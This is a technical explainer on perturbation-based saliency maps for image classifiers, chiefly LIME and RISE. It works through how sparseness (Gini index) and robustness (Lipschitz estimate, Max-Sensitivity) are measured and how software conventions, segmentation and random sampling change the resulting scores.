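# Robustness and sparseness in perturbation-based saliency maps: LIME, RISE and the methods between them

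## Saliency maps made by masking, and how their sparseness and robustness are measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as 0.92 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat". The scores don't show which parts of the image produced them. A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel a number for its estimated importance to the classifier's output. It is usually displayed as a heat map on top of the image.

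Some methods compute the map from gradients, the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, so they need access to the inside of the network. Perturbation-based methods only need to run the classifier. They hide part of the image, run the classifier again and attribute the change in the score to the hidden part. If hiding the dog's head lowers the "dog" score from 0.92 to 0.31, and hiding a patch of grass lowers it only to 0.90, the head gets a high value and the grass a low one.

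A mask is the array that records which parts of the image stay visible (value 1) and which do not (value 0). Some methods also allow values in between. A classifier cannot take an image with holes in it, so something has to occupy the hidden places. This is the fill: black, grey, the mean colour of the region, a blurred copy of the original, or content that an inpainting model invents. For an image x, a mask M and a fill b, the classifier receives, pixel by pixel,

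M · x + (1 − M) · b

The choice of fill for the masked region affects the saliency map, because the change in the model's score reflects both the content removed and the content added. A black patch on a snowfield, for example, hides some of the snow but also adds a dark shape, which can change the score.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. LIME divides an image into superpixels (connected regions of similar pixels), hides random subsets of them, and runs the classifier on the resulting images. It then fits a linear model, called the surrogate model, to the classifier's scores. Each superpixel's coefficient in this model is used as its importance. Users often display only the few superpixels with the largest coefficients.

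RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko published in 2018, masks the image without segmenting it. It draws random low-resolution grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, and runs the classifier on the image under each of these masks (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*). The saliency map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by the classifier's score for the image under that mask.

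LIME's maps concentrate on a few regions but can change sharply after a small change to the image. RISE's maps remain stable under such changes, but they give almost every pixel the same value. The formulas researchers use to measure sparseness and robustness affect how large these differences appear.

### Why users want sparse, robust and faithful maps

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas that machine learning papers use to describe explanations, and found that papers often use the same word for different quantities and different words for the same one. For example, some papers write "stability" where others write "robustness", and a few use "fidelity". Subhash, Chen and colleagues sort the formulas into four groups, of which faithfulness, compactness and robustness matter for saliency maps. The fourth, homogeneity, concerns whether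 explanations are equally good for different groups of inputs.

Faithfulness is how well a map agrees with what the classifier responds to. A user with an unfaithful map will draw wrong conclusions about the classifier, however clear and steady the map is. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a correct map to compare with. The usual tests remove the pixels with the highest values and check whether the score falls, so they need their own fill to replace those pixels. Stassin and colleagues ran six faithfulness tests with four fills (black, white, random and uniform). Selectivity ranked the methods similarly across fills, with rank correlations above 0.85. For Pixel Flipping and Monotonicity Arya, the correlation between the rankings under two fills sometimes fell below 0.2. The study also included three dummy maps that ignore the classifier: random noise, an edge filter and a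 fixed Gaussian blob in the centre of the image. None of the six tests consistently ranked all three near the bottom.

Sparseness is the degree to which a map's total importance is concentrated in a few pixels. It is part of what Subhash and colleagues call compactness, the mental effort an explanation requires of its reader, although they observe that the formulas in use measure some notion of size. Checking a highlighted tenth of the image, such as a dog's head or a watermark in the corner, is easier for the user than searching a nearly uniform map for small differences.

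A sparser map is not always better. Subhash and colleagues compare a patient who wants to know what to change to lower a cardiac risk with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The patient needs a short list without false entries, while the scientist may prefer a long one because she can remove false entries but cannot recover omitted ones. Sparseness can also conflict with faithfulness. If a classifier responds to a texture that covers the whole image, a map with one bright spot is sparse but wrong. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) lists sparseness, stability and faithfulness as the three things a trustworthy map needs. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) reports sparseness only as a description of how concentrated a map is, which is safer when the classifier's evidence may be spread out.

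Robustness is how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. Users tend to assume that an explanation of one image also holds for another that looks the same to them, and Subhash and colleagues warn that they may act wrongly if it does not. Attackers can also exploit a lack of robustness by altering an image imperceptibly until the method produces the map they want. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two more reasons to want robustness. The first is that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. The second is that if the explanation is a simplified model, as LIME's surrogate is, and it is robust, people can use it in place of the complex model within a small neighbourhood.

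Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also raise an objection to their own requirement. They ask whether the map should include noisy pixels when the classifier itself is unstable and responds to background noise in one image but not in its near-copy. Their answer depends on the map's purpose. Someone debugging the classifier wants an exact trace from output to input, including artefacts. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the classifier uses consistently, and may reasonably ask for an explanation that is more robust than the classifier.

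Subhash and colleagues point out that part of the change in a saliency map follows from the curvature of the classifier's function, but that an explanation can change faster than the function it describes. Only that excess counts against the method, so a sensible test for comparing methods uses pairs of images on which the classifier's scores are almost equal.

### Changes in the image and changes in the random masks

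LIME and RISE both draw their masks at random, so two runs on the same image give different maps. Using more masks reduces this run-to-run variation towards zero, but does not necessarily make the map robust, because it can still be sensitive to changes in the image.

A robustness test with fresh masks for each image mixes the two effects. Let A(x) be the map of image x from one run, Ā(x) the average map over endlessly many runs, and V(x) the variance of A(x) summed over all pixels. For an original image x and a slightly changed image x′, with independent draws of masks, the expected squared distance between the maps is

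E‖A(x) − A(x′)‖² = ‖Ā(x) − Ā(x′)‖² + V(x) + V(x′)

The first term on the right is the effect of the changed image, and the other two come from sampling. The maps from two runs on the unchanged image have an expected squared distance of 2V(x). A researcher who measures this first can subtract it, as long as the variance is about the same for both images. A researcher can also fix the random seed so that both images get the same masks. This is straightforward for RISE. For LIME it works only if the segmentation algorithm cuts both images into the same superpixels, because otherwise the same string of zeros and ones hides different regions.

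### The Gini index

The usual measure of sparseness comes from economics, where the Gini index describes the inequality of incomes. Martino and Tschiatschek refer for their version to a 2009 comparison of sparsity measures by Niall Hurley and Scott Rickard. For a map with N non-negative values, sorted from the smallest v₁ to the largest v_N, one convenient form is

G = [ Σ (2k − N − 1) · v_k ] / [ N · Σ v_k ]

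where both sums run over the ranks k from 1 to N. The bracket (2k − N − 1) is a weight that depends only on rank. It is negative for the smaller half of the values, positive for the larger half, and adds up to zero over all ranks. The index is therefore large when the top-ranked pixels hold most of the total.

Three results follow from this formula.

A uniform map scores 0. If every value equals a, the numerator is a times the sum of the weights, which is zero.

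A binary map, with the value 1 on a fraction q of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, scores 1 − q. Let K = qN be the number of pixels with the value 1. They occupy the top K ranks, where the average weight is N − K, so the numerator is K(N − K). The denominator is NK, and the quotient is (N − K)/N = 1 − q. A LIME display that marks a tenth of the image scores 0.90, and one that marks three tenths scores 0.70. The user largely determines this score by choosing how many superpixels to show, and the classifier has no direct effect on it. A map with a single non-zero pixel has the highest possible score, 1 − 1/N, which is 0.99998 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

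Adding a constant c to every pixel of a map with mean m multiplies the Gini index by m/(m + c). The numerator does not change, because the pixels keep their ranks and the weights sum to zero. The denominator grows from N · Nm to N · N(m + c). For example, adding 0.45 to each pixel of a map with mean 0.05 and Gini index 0.60 lowers the index to 0.60 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.06.

Such a constant is an offset, the part of a map's value that is the same for every pixel. It doesn't change the ranking of the pixels or the differences between them, so a heat map whose colours run from the map's lowest value to its highest looks the same with or without it. Readers can therefore come to opposite views of the same map depending on whether they look at the picture or the index.

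Multiplying a map by a positive number does not change the index, so dividing each map by its maximum beforehand has no effect. Subtracting the minimum changes the index because it removes an offset.

LIME gives a superpixel a negative value when hiding it raises the score, and negative values must be converted before the formula can be applied. A common choice is to take absolute values, as a tutorial notebook from Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, does when it computes sparseness. Another is to set negative values to zero. The map (−1, 0, 0, 1) has a Gini index of 0.50 with absolute values and 0.75 with negative values set to zero.

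The index also does not depend on where the pixels are. Ten bright pixels scattered over the image score the same as ten in one patch, although a person will find the patch much easier to read.

A map with a Gini index of 0.06 is close to flat compared with published values for gradient-based maps. Bhusal and colleagues measured plain gradient maps on conventionally trained networks and found average indices of 0.54 on FMNIST, which contains images of clothing, 0.49 on CIFAR-10, and 0.51 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the values were 0.77, 0.61 and 0.63.

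Some researchers use the entropy of the pixels' shares instead of the Gini index. The choice hardly affects how methods rank. Stassin and colleagues compared the two measures over twelve kinds of map and found rank correlations between 0.94 and 1.0 on two datasets. Entropy has the same weakness as the Gini index when maps are offset, because adding a constant to every pixel makes the shares more equal.

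### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola borrowed their measure of robustness from calculus. A function is locally Lipschitz at a point if, near that point, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest such multiple describes how steep the function can get. With A(x) again for the map of image x, their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

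The double bars with the index 2 stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The comparison is restricted to a neighbourhood because unrelated images are not expected to have similar maps.

Most explanation methods provide no derivative to follow, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one. They set ε to 0.1 and, for convenience, searched a box around the image rather than a ball. They ran 200 trials per image for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, another perturbation method, because each map takes longer to compute. The search can miss the worst neighbour, especially with fewer trials, so the lower number tends to make LIME look more robust. For categorical data, they defined a second version of the measure that takes the neighbours from the test set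 and needs no search.

The estimate depends on the scale of the map, so multiplying every value by ten makes L(x) ten times as large. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the ratio unitless and propose no ideal value for it, only comparisons between methods. Such comparisons are valid only if the methods return values on comparable scales, which is not true in general.

A second difficulty arises when a tiny change in the image can change the map abruptly. Suppose that two maps differ by 0.5 however close the images are. The ratio is then 5 at an image distance of 0.1 and 500 at 0.001. The documentation for Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, notes that an explanation need not be continuous, in which case the Lipschitz ratio has no upper bound. LIME's map can change abruptly whenever a tiny change in the image alters the segmentation, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute its high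 sensitivity to its sparse superpixel-based maps. Run-to-run variation has the same effect, even for a method that is robust on average. The sampling difference between two maps does not shrink as the images get closer, but the image distance in the denominator does, so the search favours the nearest neighbours.

### Max-Sensitivity

Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure without this problem in 2019, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Max-Sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a small radius r, with no division by the distance between the images:

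S(x) = max ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

If the values of the map are bounded, S(x) is bounded too. Software estimates it by adding random noise to the image several times and keeping the largest change in the map. By default, Captum draws ten noisy copies and moves each input value by at most 0.02, while Quantus draws 200 with a noise setting of 0.2. These defaults matter when comparing published numbers, because more draws can only raise the maximum and stronger noise will usually raise it too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead search for the worst neighbour, which is a stricter test than random noise.

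The computation required keeps the number of draws low in practice. Stassin and colleagues used ten noisy copies per image and 4,000 masks for each RISE map. Scoring RISE on one image therefore takes eleven maps, one for the original and one for each copy, or 44,000 runs of the classifier. They also computed Avg-Sensitivity, which uses the mean over the noisy copies instead of the maximum used by Max-Sensitivity. The two measures ranked methods very similarly, with correlations of 0.88, 0.91 and 1.0 in three settings.

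Their dummy maps show that a good robustness score is no evidence that a map has anything to do with the classifier. The Gaussian blob is the same for every image, so its Max-Sensitivity is zero and it ranked first on that measure. It did badly on the sparseness measures because it is broad. The edge filter ranked among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate. Stassin and colleagues regard this as a fault in the measure, since noise creates new edges. But the measure may be working as defined, because an edge filter is a simple operation on neighbouring pixels. Its output changes in step with its input, so the ratio of the changes can stay moderate.

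### What the different versions divide by

The change in a map needs a yardstick, and the available programs use different ones under the same name. One option is the relative change, the Euclidean distance between two maps divided by the Euclidean norm of the first:

‖A(x) − A(x′)‖₂ / ‖A(x)‖₂

Captum's version of Max-Sensitivity is the largest relative change over the noisy copies. Martino and Tschiatschek also report the largest relative change, after scaling each map to norm 1. The original definition by Yeh and colleagues uses the change itself, without dividing it by anything. The documentation of attribench, a library for benchmarking explanation methods, describes this original form, but the library also contains a function that divides each map by its largest absolute value. BEExAI, another evaluation library, divides the change by the norm of the noise, so its score is a kind of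 Lipschitz ratio and has the dependence on distance that Max-Sensitivity was meant to avoid.

The local Lipschitz estimate divides by the distance between the two images and leaves the maps as they are.

The Quantus documentation specifies a Frobenius norm, which for a map is the same as the Euclidean norm, in both the numerator and the denominator, but does not specify whether the denominator is the norm of the map or of the input image. Some scores in the toolkit's ImageNet notebook fit the image better. Without any rescaling of the maps, Avg-Sensitivity is 0.024 for plain gradient maps and 5,729 for FusionGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of both the image and the network. If the denominator were the norm of the map, plain gradient maps, which are notoriously noisy, would change by only about 2 percent of their own norm and FusionGrad maps by thousands of times theirs,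 which would be strange. If it is the norm of the image, the two scores may differ simply because the maps are in very different units. The notebook labels the stored scores "dummy" data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

If Quantus does divide by the image's norm, the score depends on whether it rescales the maps first. The documentation is inconsistent here too. The function's signature has rescaling off by default, but the description of the setting gives the default as "True". Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started.ipynb* turns rescaling on for Max-Sensitivity and also takes absolute values. The standard rescaling divides a map by its maximum. Earlier versions used another rule, which the developers replaced because it treated positive and negative values differently, according to Quantus' list of software changes, *What's Changed*. A paper that reports only "Max-Sensitivity, computed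 with Quantus" therefore omits the version, the rescaling and the noise, which a reader needs to know.

### A worked example with four cells

An image of four cells shows how much these choices matter. Suppose one method returns the map (0, 0, 0, 1) and another returns (9, 9, 9, 10). The second map is the first with 9 added to every cell, so in both the fourth cell scores 1 higher than the others.

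The first map is binary and covers a quarter of the image, so its mean is 0.25 and its Gini index is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Adding the offset of 9 multiplies the index by 0.25/(0.25 + 9), or about 0.027, so the second map has a Gini index of 0.02.

If a slight change to the image moves the peak from the fourth cell to the third in both maps, they become (0, 0, 1, 0) and (9, 9, 10, 9). In each map, one cell loses 1 and another gains 1, so the distance between the old and new maps is √2, or 1.41. The norm of (0, 0, 0, 1) is 1, so the relative change is 1.41. The norm of (9, 9, 9, 10) is √343, or 18.5, so the relative change is 0.08.

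The table shows the result under each convention. The image has a norm of 2 in the second row, and the two images are 0.1 apart in the third.

| Treatment of the maps | Peak moves in (0, 0, 0, 1) | Peak moves in (9, 9, 9, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No division (original Max-Sensitivity) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Division by the norm of the image | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Division by the distance between the images (local Lipschitz) | 14.1 | 14.1 |
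| Division by the norm of the map (relative change) | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| Each map divided by its maximum, no further division | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Each map divided by its maximum, then by the norm of the map | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| Minimum subtracted from each map, no further division | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two methods are equally robust under the first three conventions. Under the next three, the second method appears ten to eighteen times as robust as the first, although its peak moved just as far. Dividing by the maximum alone produces most of this difference, so turning on rescaling in Quantus favours the flat map whichever norm is in the denominator.

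The effect is general. A map can be written as a pattern u with mean m and standard deviation s, plus an offset c. Its norm is √N · √((m + c)² + s²). If the offset is large and the same for both images, the relative change shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(m + c), and the Gini index shrinks exactly in that proportion. A large offset alone will therefore make a method look robust but not sparse.

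A change in the offset can instead raise the relative change. Suppose the change in the image leaves the pattern the same but raises every cell by 1, from (9, 9, 9, 10) to (10, 10, 10, 11). The distance is 2 and the relative change is 0.11, more than for the moved peak. In a map that consists mostly of offset, the relative change is therefore more sensitive to shifts in the general level than to shifts in the pattern, even though users need the pattern to know where to look.

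Relative change also penalises sparse maps severely because it can ignore how far a bright pixel moves. Two non-negative maps of equal norm can differ by at most √2 times that norm, and they reach this limit whenever they have no non-zero cell in common. If a map has a single bright pixel, moving it to the neighbouring pixel, which a user would hardly notice, therefore produces the same relative change as moving it to the opposite corner.

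Subtracting the minimum from every map before computing either measure removes the offset, but it can also amplify noise. Suppose a method finds no important cells and returns (9, 9, 9, 9.01), where the last 0.01 is sampling noise. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the maximum gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which has a Gini index of 0.75. If the noise falls on another cell in the next run, the relative change is 1.41.

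## How LIME divides an image into superpixels and arrives at a sparse map

Sparseness was one of the aims of LIME's design. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that users cannot be expected to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight. They defined an explanation as the simple model g that minimises

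L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's score for one class, L is the error of g as an approximation of f, π gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For images, g is a linear model with one coefficient per superpixel. Ω is zero if at most K coefficients are non-zero and infinite otherwise, so an explanation can have at most K non-zero superpixels.

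The published code departs from this definition in several places, and its sparseness has a different origin.

### From the image to the coefficients

With its default settings, LIME's published code first segments the image with quickshift, an algorithm that treats each pixel as a point with three colour and two position coordinates and groups the pixels that cluster together (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The user sets quickshift's parameters, which together with the image determine the number of superpixels. For a photograph of a hyena, *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) reports 50 superpixels with a distance limit of 8.7 and 200 with a limit of 3.6.

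LIME then draws 1,000 random vectors with one entry per superpixel. Each entry is 1 or 0 with equal probability. A superpixel stays visible if its entry is 1, and the fill replaces all of its pixels if the entry is 0. LIME runs the classifier on each masked image and records the score for the class that the user wants to explain.

By default, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with its own mean colour. This removes texture and detail but barely changes a plain region. Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas suggest that such a region can get a coefficient near zero even if the classifier depends on it. Rashid and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of an indigo bunting. With a black fill, the scores of the masked images covered the whole range from low to high, but with the mean colour most stayed near the top, which left the regression little variation to explain. Agarwal and Nguyen's variant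 LIME-G, from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), instead uses an inpainting model to generate the hidden content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared it with ordinary LIME on 100 ImageNet images, using a test that crops the image to a rectangle around the highest-valued superpixels and rewards small crops that the classifier still recognises. The mean scores were almost equal, at −1.64 for LIME-G and −1.63 for LIME, where lower is better.

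Each masked image also gets a weight that depends on its distance from the original. The code uses the cosine distance between the random vector and a vector of ones, which stands for the unmasked image. If a share v of the superpixels is visible, this distance is 1 − √v, so the weight is

π = exp( −(1 − √v)² / (2ν²) )

The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default. (Rashid and colleagues print the formula without the factor 2, which makes the weights fall faster.) An image with half its superpixels visible has a weight of 0.50. With 50 superpixels, about 97 percent of the random vectors leave between 18 and 32 visible, and their weights range only from 0.28 to 0.73.

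Finally, LIME fits the surrogate model by weighted ridge regression. Let yᵢ be the classifier's score on masked image i, and zᵢⱼ the entry for superpixel j in the vector that produced it. LIME chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ · (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ · ‖β‖²

Ridge regression minimizes the surrogate's weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients, with λ = 1 by default. With 1,000 masked images, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 1 percent. Ridge regression does not set coefficients to exactly zero, so almost every superpixel keeps a nonzero value.

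When the kernel is so wide that all masked images count equally, and with enough samples, the coefficient βⱼ is the average score with superpixel j visible minus the average score with it hidden. Garreau and Mardaoui express it as twice the difference between the average score with the superpixel visible and the overall average, which is equivalent because each superpixel is visible half the time. If the "dog" score averages 0.60 when the head is visible and 0.20 when it is hidden, the head's coefficient is 0.40.

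These averages come from images with about half of the superpixels masked. With 50 superpixels, a random vector leaves 40 or more visible only about once in 84,000 draws, so a run of 1,000 will almost never include a lightly masked image. The coefficients therefore describe the classifier's behaviour some distance from the original image, although the L in LIME stands for "local". The procedure in the 2016 paper differed in that it also drew the number of visible superpixels at random.

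| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Fill | Grey | Mean colour of the superpixel |
| Random vectors | Number of visible superpixels drawn uniformly | Coin toss for each superpixel |
| Distance | Euclidean distance suggested for images | Cosine distance between vectors |
| Surrogate | Lasso selects K superpixels, then least squares | Ridge regression on all superpixels |
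| Display | Positive superpixels among K = 10 | Usually the five largest positive coefficients |

Programs built on LIME change the settings again. DIANNA, a Python toolkit for explanations, wraps the published code, and its *Source code for lime_image* sets 5,000 samples, ten superpixels and a kernel width of 25. At that width every masked image has a weight above 0.999, so the distance weighting has almost no effect. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count the fill and the way of sampling masked images among the assumptions that any study using such maps should report.

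### Binary vectors, binary maps and coefficient maps

Descriptions of LIME use "binary" for different objects. The random vectors are binary because they switch superpixels on and off. They are inputs to the procedure, always have about half their entries set to 1, and contain no information about importance.

LIME can produce a binary map by sorting the coefficients, setting the pixels of the selected superpixels to 1 and setting all other pixels to 0. Rashid and colleagues note that LIME has no rule for how many superpixels to select and leaves the number to the user.

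The other output, the coefficient map, gives every pixel the coefficient of its superpixel. It therefore has one value per superpixel, and some values are usually negative.

The original code can produce a picture that tints helpful superpixels green and harmful ones red, with varying opacity. According to the documentation of VisuaLIME, a separate implementation of LIME, the opacity of each superpixel depends on the brightest colour value in that part of the original image, not on the coefficient, although the picture is easy to mistake for a coefficient map.

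A paper that reports a sparseness score needs to state whether it was computed on the coefficient map or the map of selected superpixels. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) take the absolute values of heat maps from Captum, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and compute a Gini-style score, so their scores describe coefficient maps. DIANNA's wrapper returns the selected superpixels by default and the coefficients only on request, so anyone who passes its default output to an evaluation library will score the selection instead.

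### How the number of superpixels sets the Gini index

A binary map's index is 1 minus the share of the image that the selected superpixels cover, so it depends on the segmentation and the display setting. With 50 superpixels of equal size and five on display, the index is 0.90 for any classifier, as long as at least five coefficients are positive. Displaying ten superpixels lowers it to 0.80. Displaying five out of 100 raises it to 0.95, so a finer segmentation makes the map look sparser even if the display setting stays the same. Real superpixels differ in size, so the index also depends on which ones LIME selects.

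In a coefficient map, the classifier does affect the Gini index. Suppose that five of 50 equal superpixels have a coefficient of 0.40 and the other 45 have 0.02. The five hold 69 percent of the map's total on 10 percent of its area. For a map with two values, the Gini index is the difference between these shares, here 0.59. It would be 0.90 if the other 45 coefficients were zero. Their small values lower it this much because they cover so much of the image.

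A real set of coefficients shows how much the index depends on how the coefficients are prepared. Arteaga's *Interpretable Machine Learning with LIME for Image Classification* explains why a network classifies a photograph as a Labrador with a probability of 0.83. Its step-by-step version of LIME uses 68 superpixels, 150 random vectors, a mid-grey fill and a linear regression without the ridge penalty. It prints all 68 coefficients, of which 44 are positive and 24 negative. They range from −0.17 to 0.52. If all superpixels are the same size, these coefficients give the following values.

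| Treatment of the 68 coefficients | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Four largest set to 1, all others to 0 (Arteaga's display) | 0.94 |
| Ten largest absolute values kept, all others set to 0 | 0.90 |
| Negative coefficients set to 0 | 0.69 |
| Absolute values, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Absolute values | 0.49 |
| Signed coefficients rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.20 |

Setting negative coefficients to zero blanks 24 of the 68 superpixels, while taking absolute values gives those superpixels positive values. The order of operations matters even more, because rescaling the signed coefficients moves the most negative one to 0 and raises a superpixel with no effect to 0.25. This offset then makes up most of the map, and the index drops to 0.20. Nishankar and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before they rescale.

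The second row of the table shows what happens if a program limits the number of non-zero coefficients, as the 2016 definition does. If only a share q of the image has non-zero values, and these values have a Gini index of G′ among themselves, the whole map has

G = 1 − q · (1 − G′)

This is never below 1 − q, the score of the corresponding binary map. DIANNA's coefficient map is zero everywhere except in the superpixels that LIME returns, at most ten by default. With 50 equal superpixels, the index of the map's absolute values is therefore at least 0.80. Because a high score for a coefficient map can also come from the limit on superpixels, a reader needs to know whether the surrogate kept all its coefficients.

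The number of superpixels also affects the size of the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui calculate this effect for an artificial classifier that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel's coefficient is about 1. If the shape is split across p superpixels and hiding any of them makes the classifier return 0, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), because the classifier returns 1 only when all the others are visible too. With four superpixels, each coefficient is about 0.125, although hiding any one of them in the full image would lower the score from 1 to 0. Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments with a handwritten digit and 1,000 samples agreed with the formula.

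Such small coefficients are harder to distinguish from the sampling noise in the rest of the map. Rashid and colleagues found that the coefficients for the hyena photograph became smaller and more alike as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200. A finer segmentation can therefore make the binary map sparser while making the coefficient map flatter.

### Whether large regions make a map look sparse

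Nishankar and colleagues found that LIME's maps were the sparsest in their benchmark, but they warn against reading this as a sign of quality. They argue that a method that works on coarse regions can score higher on sparseness than a pixel-level method merely because of its resolution.

If all superpixels are equally large, the Gini index of the pixel map equals that of the list of coefficients, so copying each coefficient to every pixel in its superpixel does not by itself raise the index. Replacing the pixels of a detailed non-negative map with their regional averages lowers the index or leaves it unchanged.

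Coarse regions can still increase sparseness in another way. LIME hides a whole superpixel at once, so effects of opposite sign can cancel before anyone takes absolute values. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for a linear classifier and black fill, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' contributions to the score. Suppose a background superpixel has 500 pixels that each contribute 0.001 and 500 that each contribute −0.001. Its coefficient is 0, so it looks empty in LIME's map, while a pixel-level map of absolute values shows 0.001 throughout. If all 1,000 pixels of a superpixel on the object contribute 0.001, its coefficient is 1. The pixel-level map therefore gives both regions the same value, while LIME's map highlights only the object. Garreau and Mardaoui also found that for sufficiently smooth classifiers, LIME's coefficients resemble sums of Integrated Gradients over the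 superpixels, so similar cancellation is likely in some real networks.

Summing contributions within a superpixel can be useful, since those that cancel may not matter to the user. But LIME and a pixel-level method therefore measure different quantities, and the difference between their Gini indices does not measure how selective they are. The coefficient map also gives more weight to large superpixels. A sum over more pixels tends to be larger, and the map copies this sum to every pixel in the region, so the region's size counts twice in the map's total.

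### What a sparse LIME map can hide

The segmentation algorithm groups pixels by colour and position and has no information about objects. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, point out that different objects sometimes fall into the same superpixel, especially in medical images and in photographs where objects overlap. If a superpixel contains a dog's ear and a piece of similarly coloured carpet, LIME always hides them together and cannot determine which one the classifier used. The map highlights the same small region in either case. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that, on biological images, explanations made with segmentation algorithms other than quickshift highlighted fewer irrelevant areas.

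LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so it does not rank the pixels within one. If an image of 224 × 224 pixels is divided into 50 superpixels, each contains about 1,000 pixels. In the binary map with five selected superpixels, about 5,000 pixels are tied for first place and 45,000 for last. A faithfulness test that removes pixels one at a time in order of importance needs a rule for breaking these ties, and its result will partly depend on that rule.

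The binary map also discards differences between superpixels. In Arteaga's example, the largest coefficient is five times the fourth largest, but the map shows both superpixels the same way. The fourth and fifth coefficients differ by only 0.00002, yet the map includes one superpixel and omits the other. With only 150 random vectors, another run could easily reverse their order. The superpixel with a coefficient of −0.17 has the third-largest effect, but the map omits it because the effect is negative.

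Some classifiers respond to properties that no selection of superpixels can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The evidence is the colour of the whole image, so hiding individual regions reveals little about it. A user who asks for the five largest positive coefficients will usually still get five highlighted regions, because small random differences are enough to rank the superpixels. A coefficient map with equal positive values everywhere would have a Gini index near 0. If the coefficients are tiny and scattered around zero, however, taking their absolute values turns the noise into a moderately sparse map.

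## Why LIME gives different maps for the same image

LIME's random masks make its coefficients differ between runs. If users fix the random seed, the program returns the same map every time because it draws the same masks, but another seed would give a different map that is just as likely to be right. *Green LIME* (2025), which applies the statistics of experimental design to LIME, calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

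*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), an early study of settings that users often choose arbitrarily, measured how much LIME's maps change with the random seed. The study used LIME to explain 1,735 ImageNet images, with 50 superpixels per image, and compared the map from one seed with the maps from four others. The main measure, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical pictures and averaged 0.59 for the network GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. Maps made from 500 masked images also differed from those made from 1,000.

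Bansal and colleagues repeated the test on versions of both networks trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. This training made gradient maps much steadier. For LIME, the structural similarity rose to 0.71 and 0.67, but the maps did not improve consistently across the study's three similarity measures. They suggest this is likely because the training protects a network against changes to individual pixels, while LIME removes whole regions. Another of the measures, which compares the directions of edges in the two maps, showed high agreement for every network, probably because the maps share the same superpixel borders.

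Averaging over a dataset can hide this variation. Bansal and colleagues also scored each map with the Insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance and records how fast the classifier's score rises. The Insertion score for a single image varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.04, but the mean over all the images hardly changed because the deviations cancelled out.

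### The sampling error of a coefficient

Real classifiers respond to combinations of superpixels. For example, a dog's legs may matter only when its head is hidden. LIME's linear surrogate cannot represent these interactions, so they leave scatter around its fit, and this scatter shifts the coefficients differently for each random sample of masks. If the classifier's score were exactly a sum of separate contributions, one per visible superpixel, any run with enough masks would recover them, apart from the slight effect of the ridge penalty.

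Let s be the standard deviation of the scatter, n the number of masked images and d the number of superpixels. If the images have similar weights and the penalty is small, the standard error of a coefficient is approximately

2s / √(n − d)

The earlier example image has 50 superpixels, five with a true coefficient of 0.40 and 45 with 0.02. With 1,000 masks and a scatter of 0.2, the standard error is 0.013. The five large coefficients rank first in every run. Each small one has about a 6 percent chance of coming out negative, and the order among them is largely random. A map showing the top five superpixels would therefore look the same every time, but one showing the top ten would add five more or less arbitrary regions. In Arteaga's example, with 68 superpixels and only 150 masks, the same scatter would give a standard error of 0.044.

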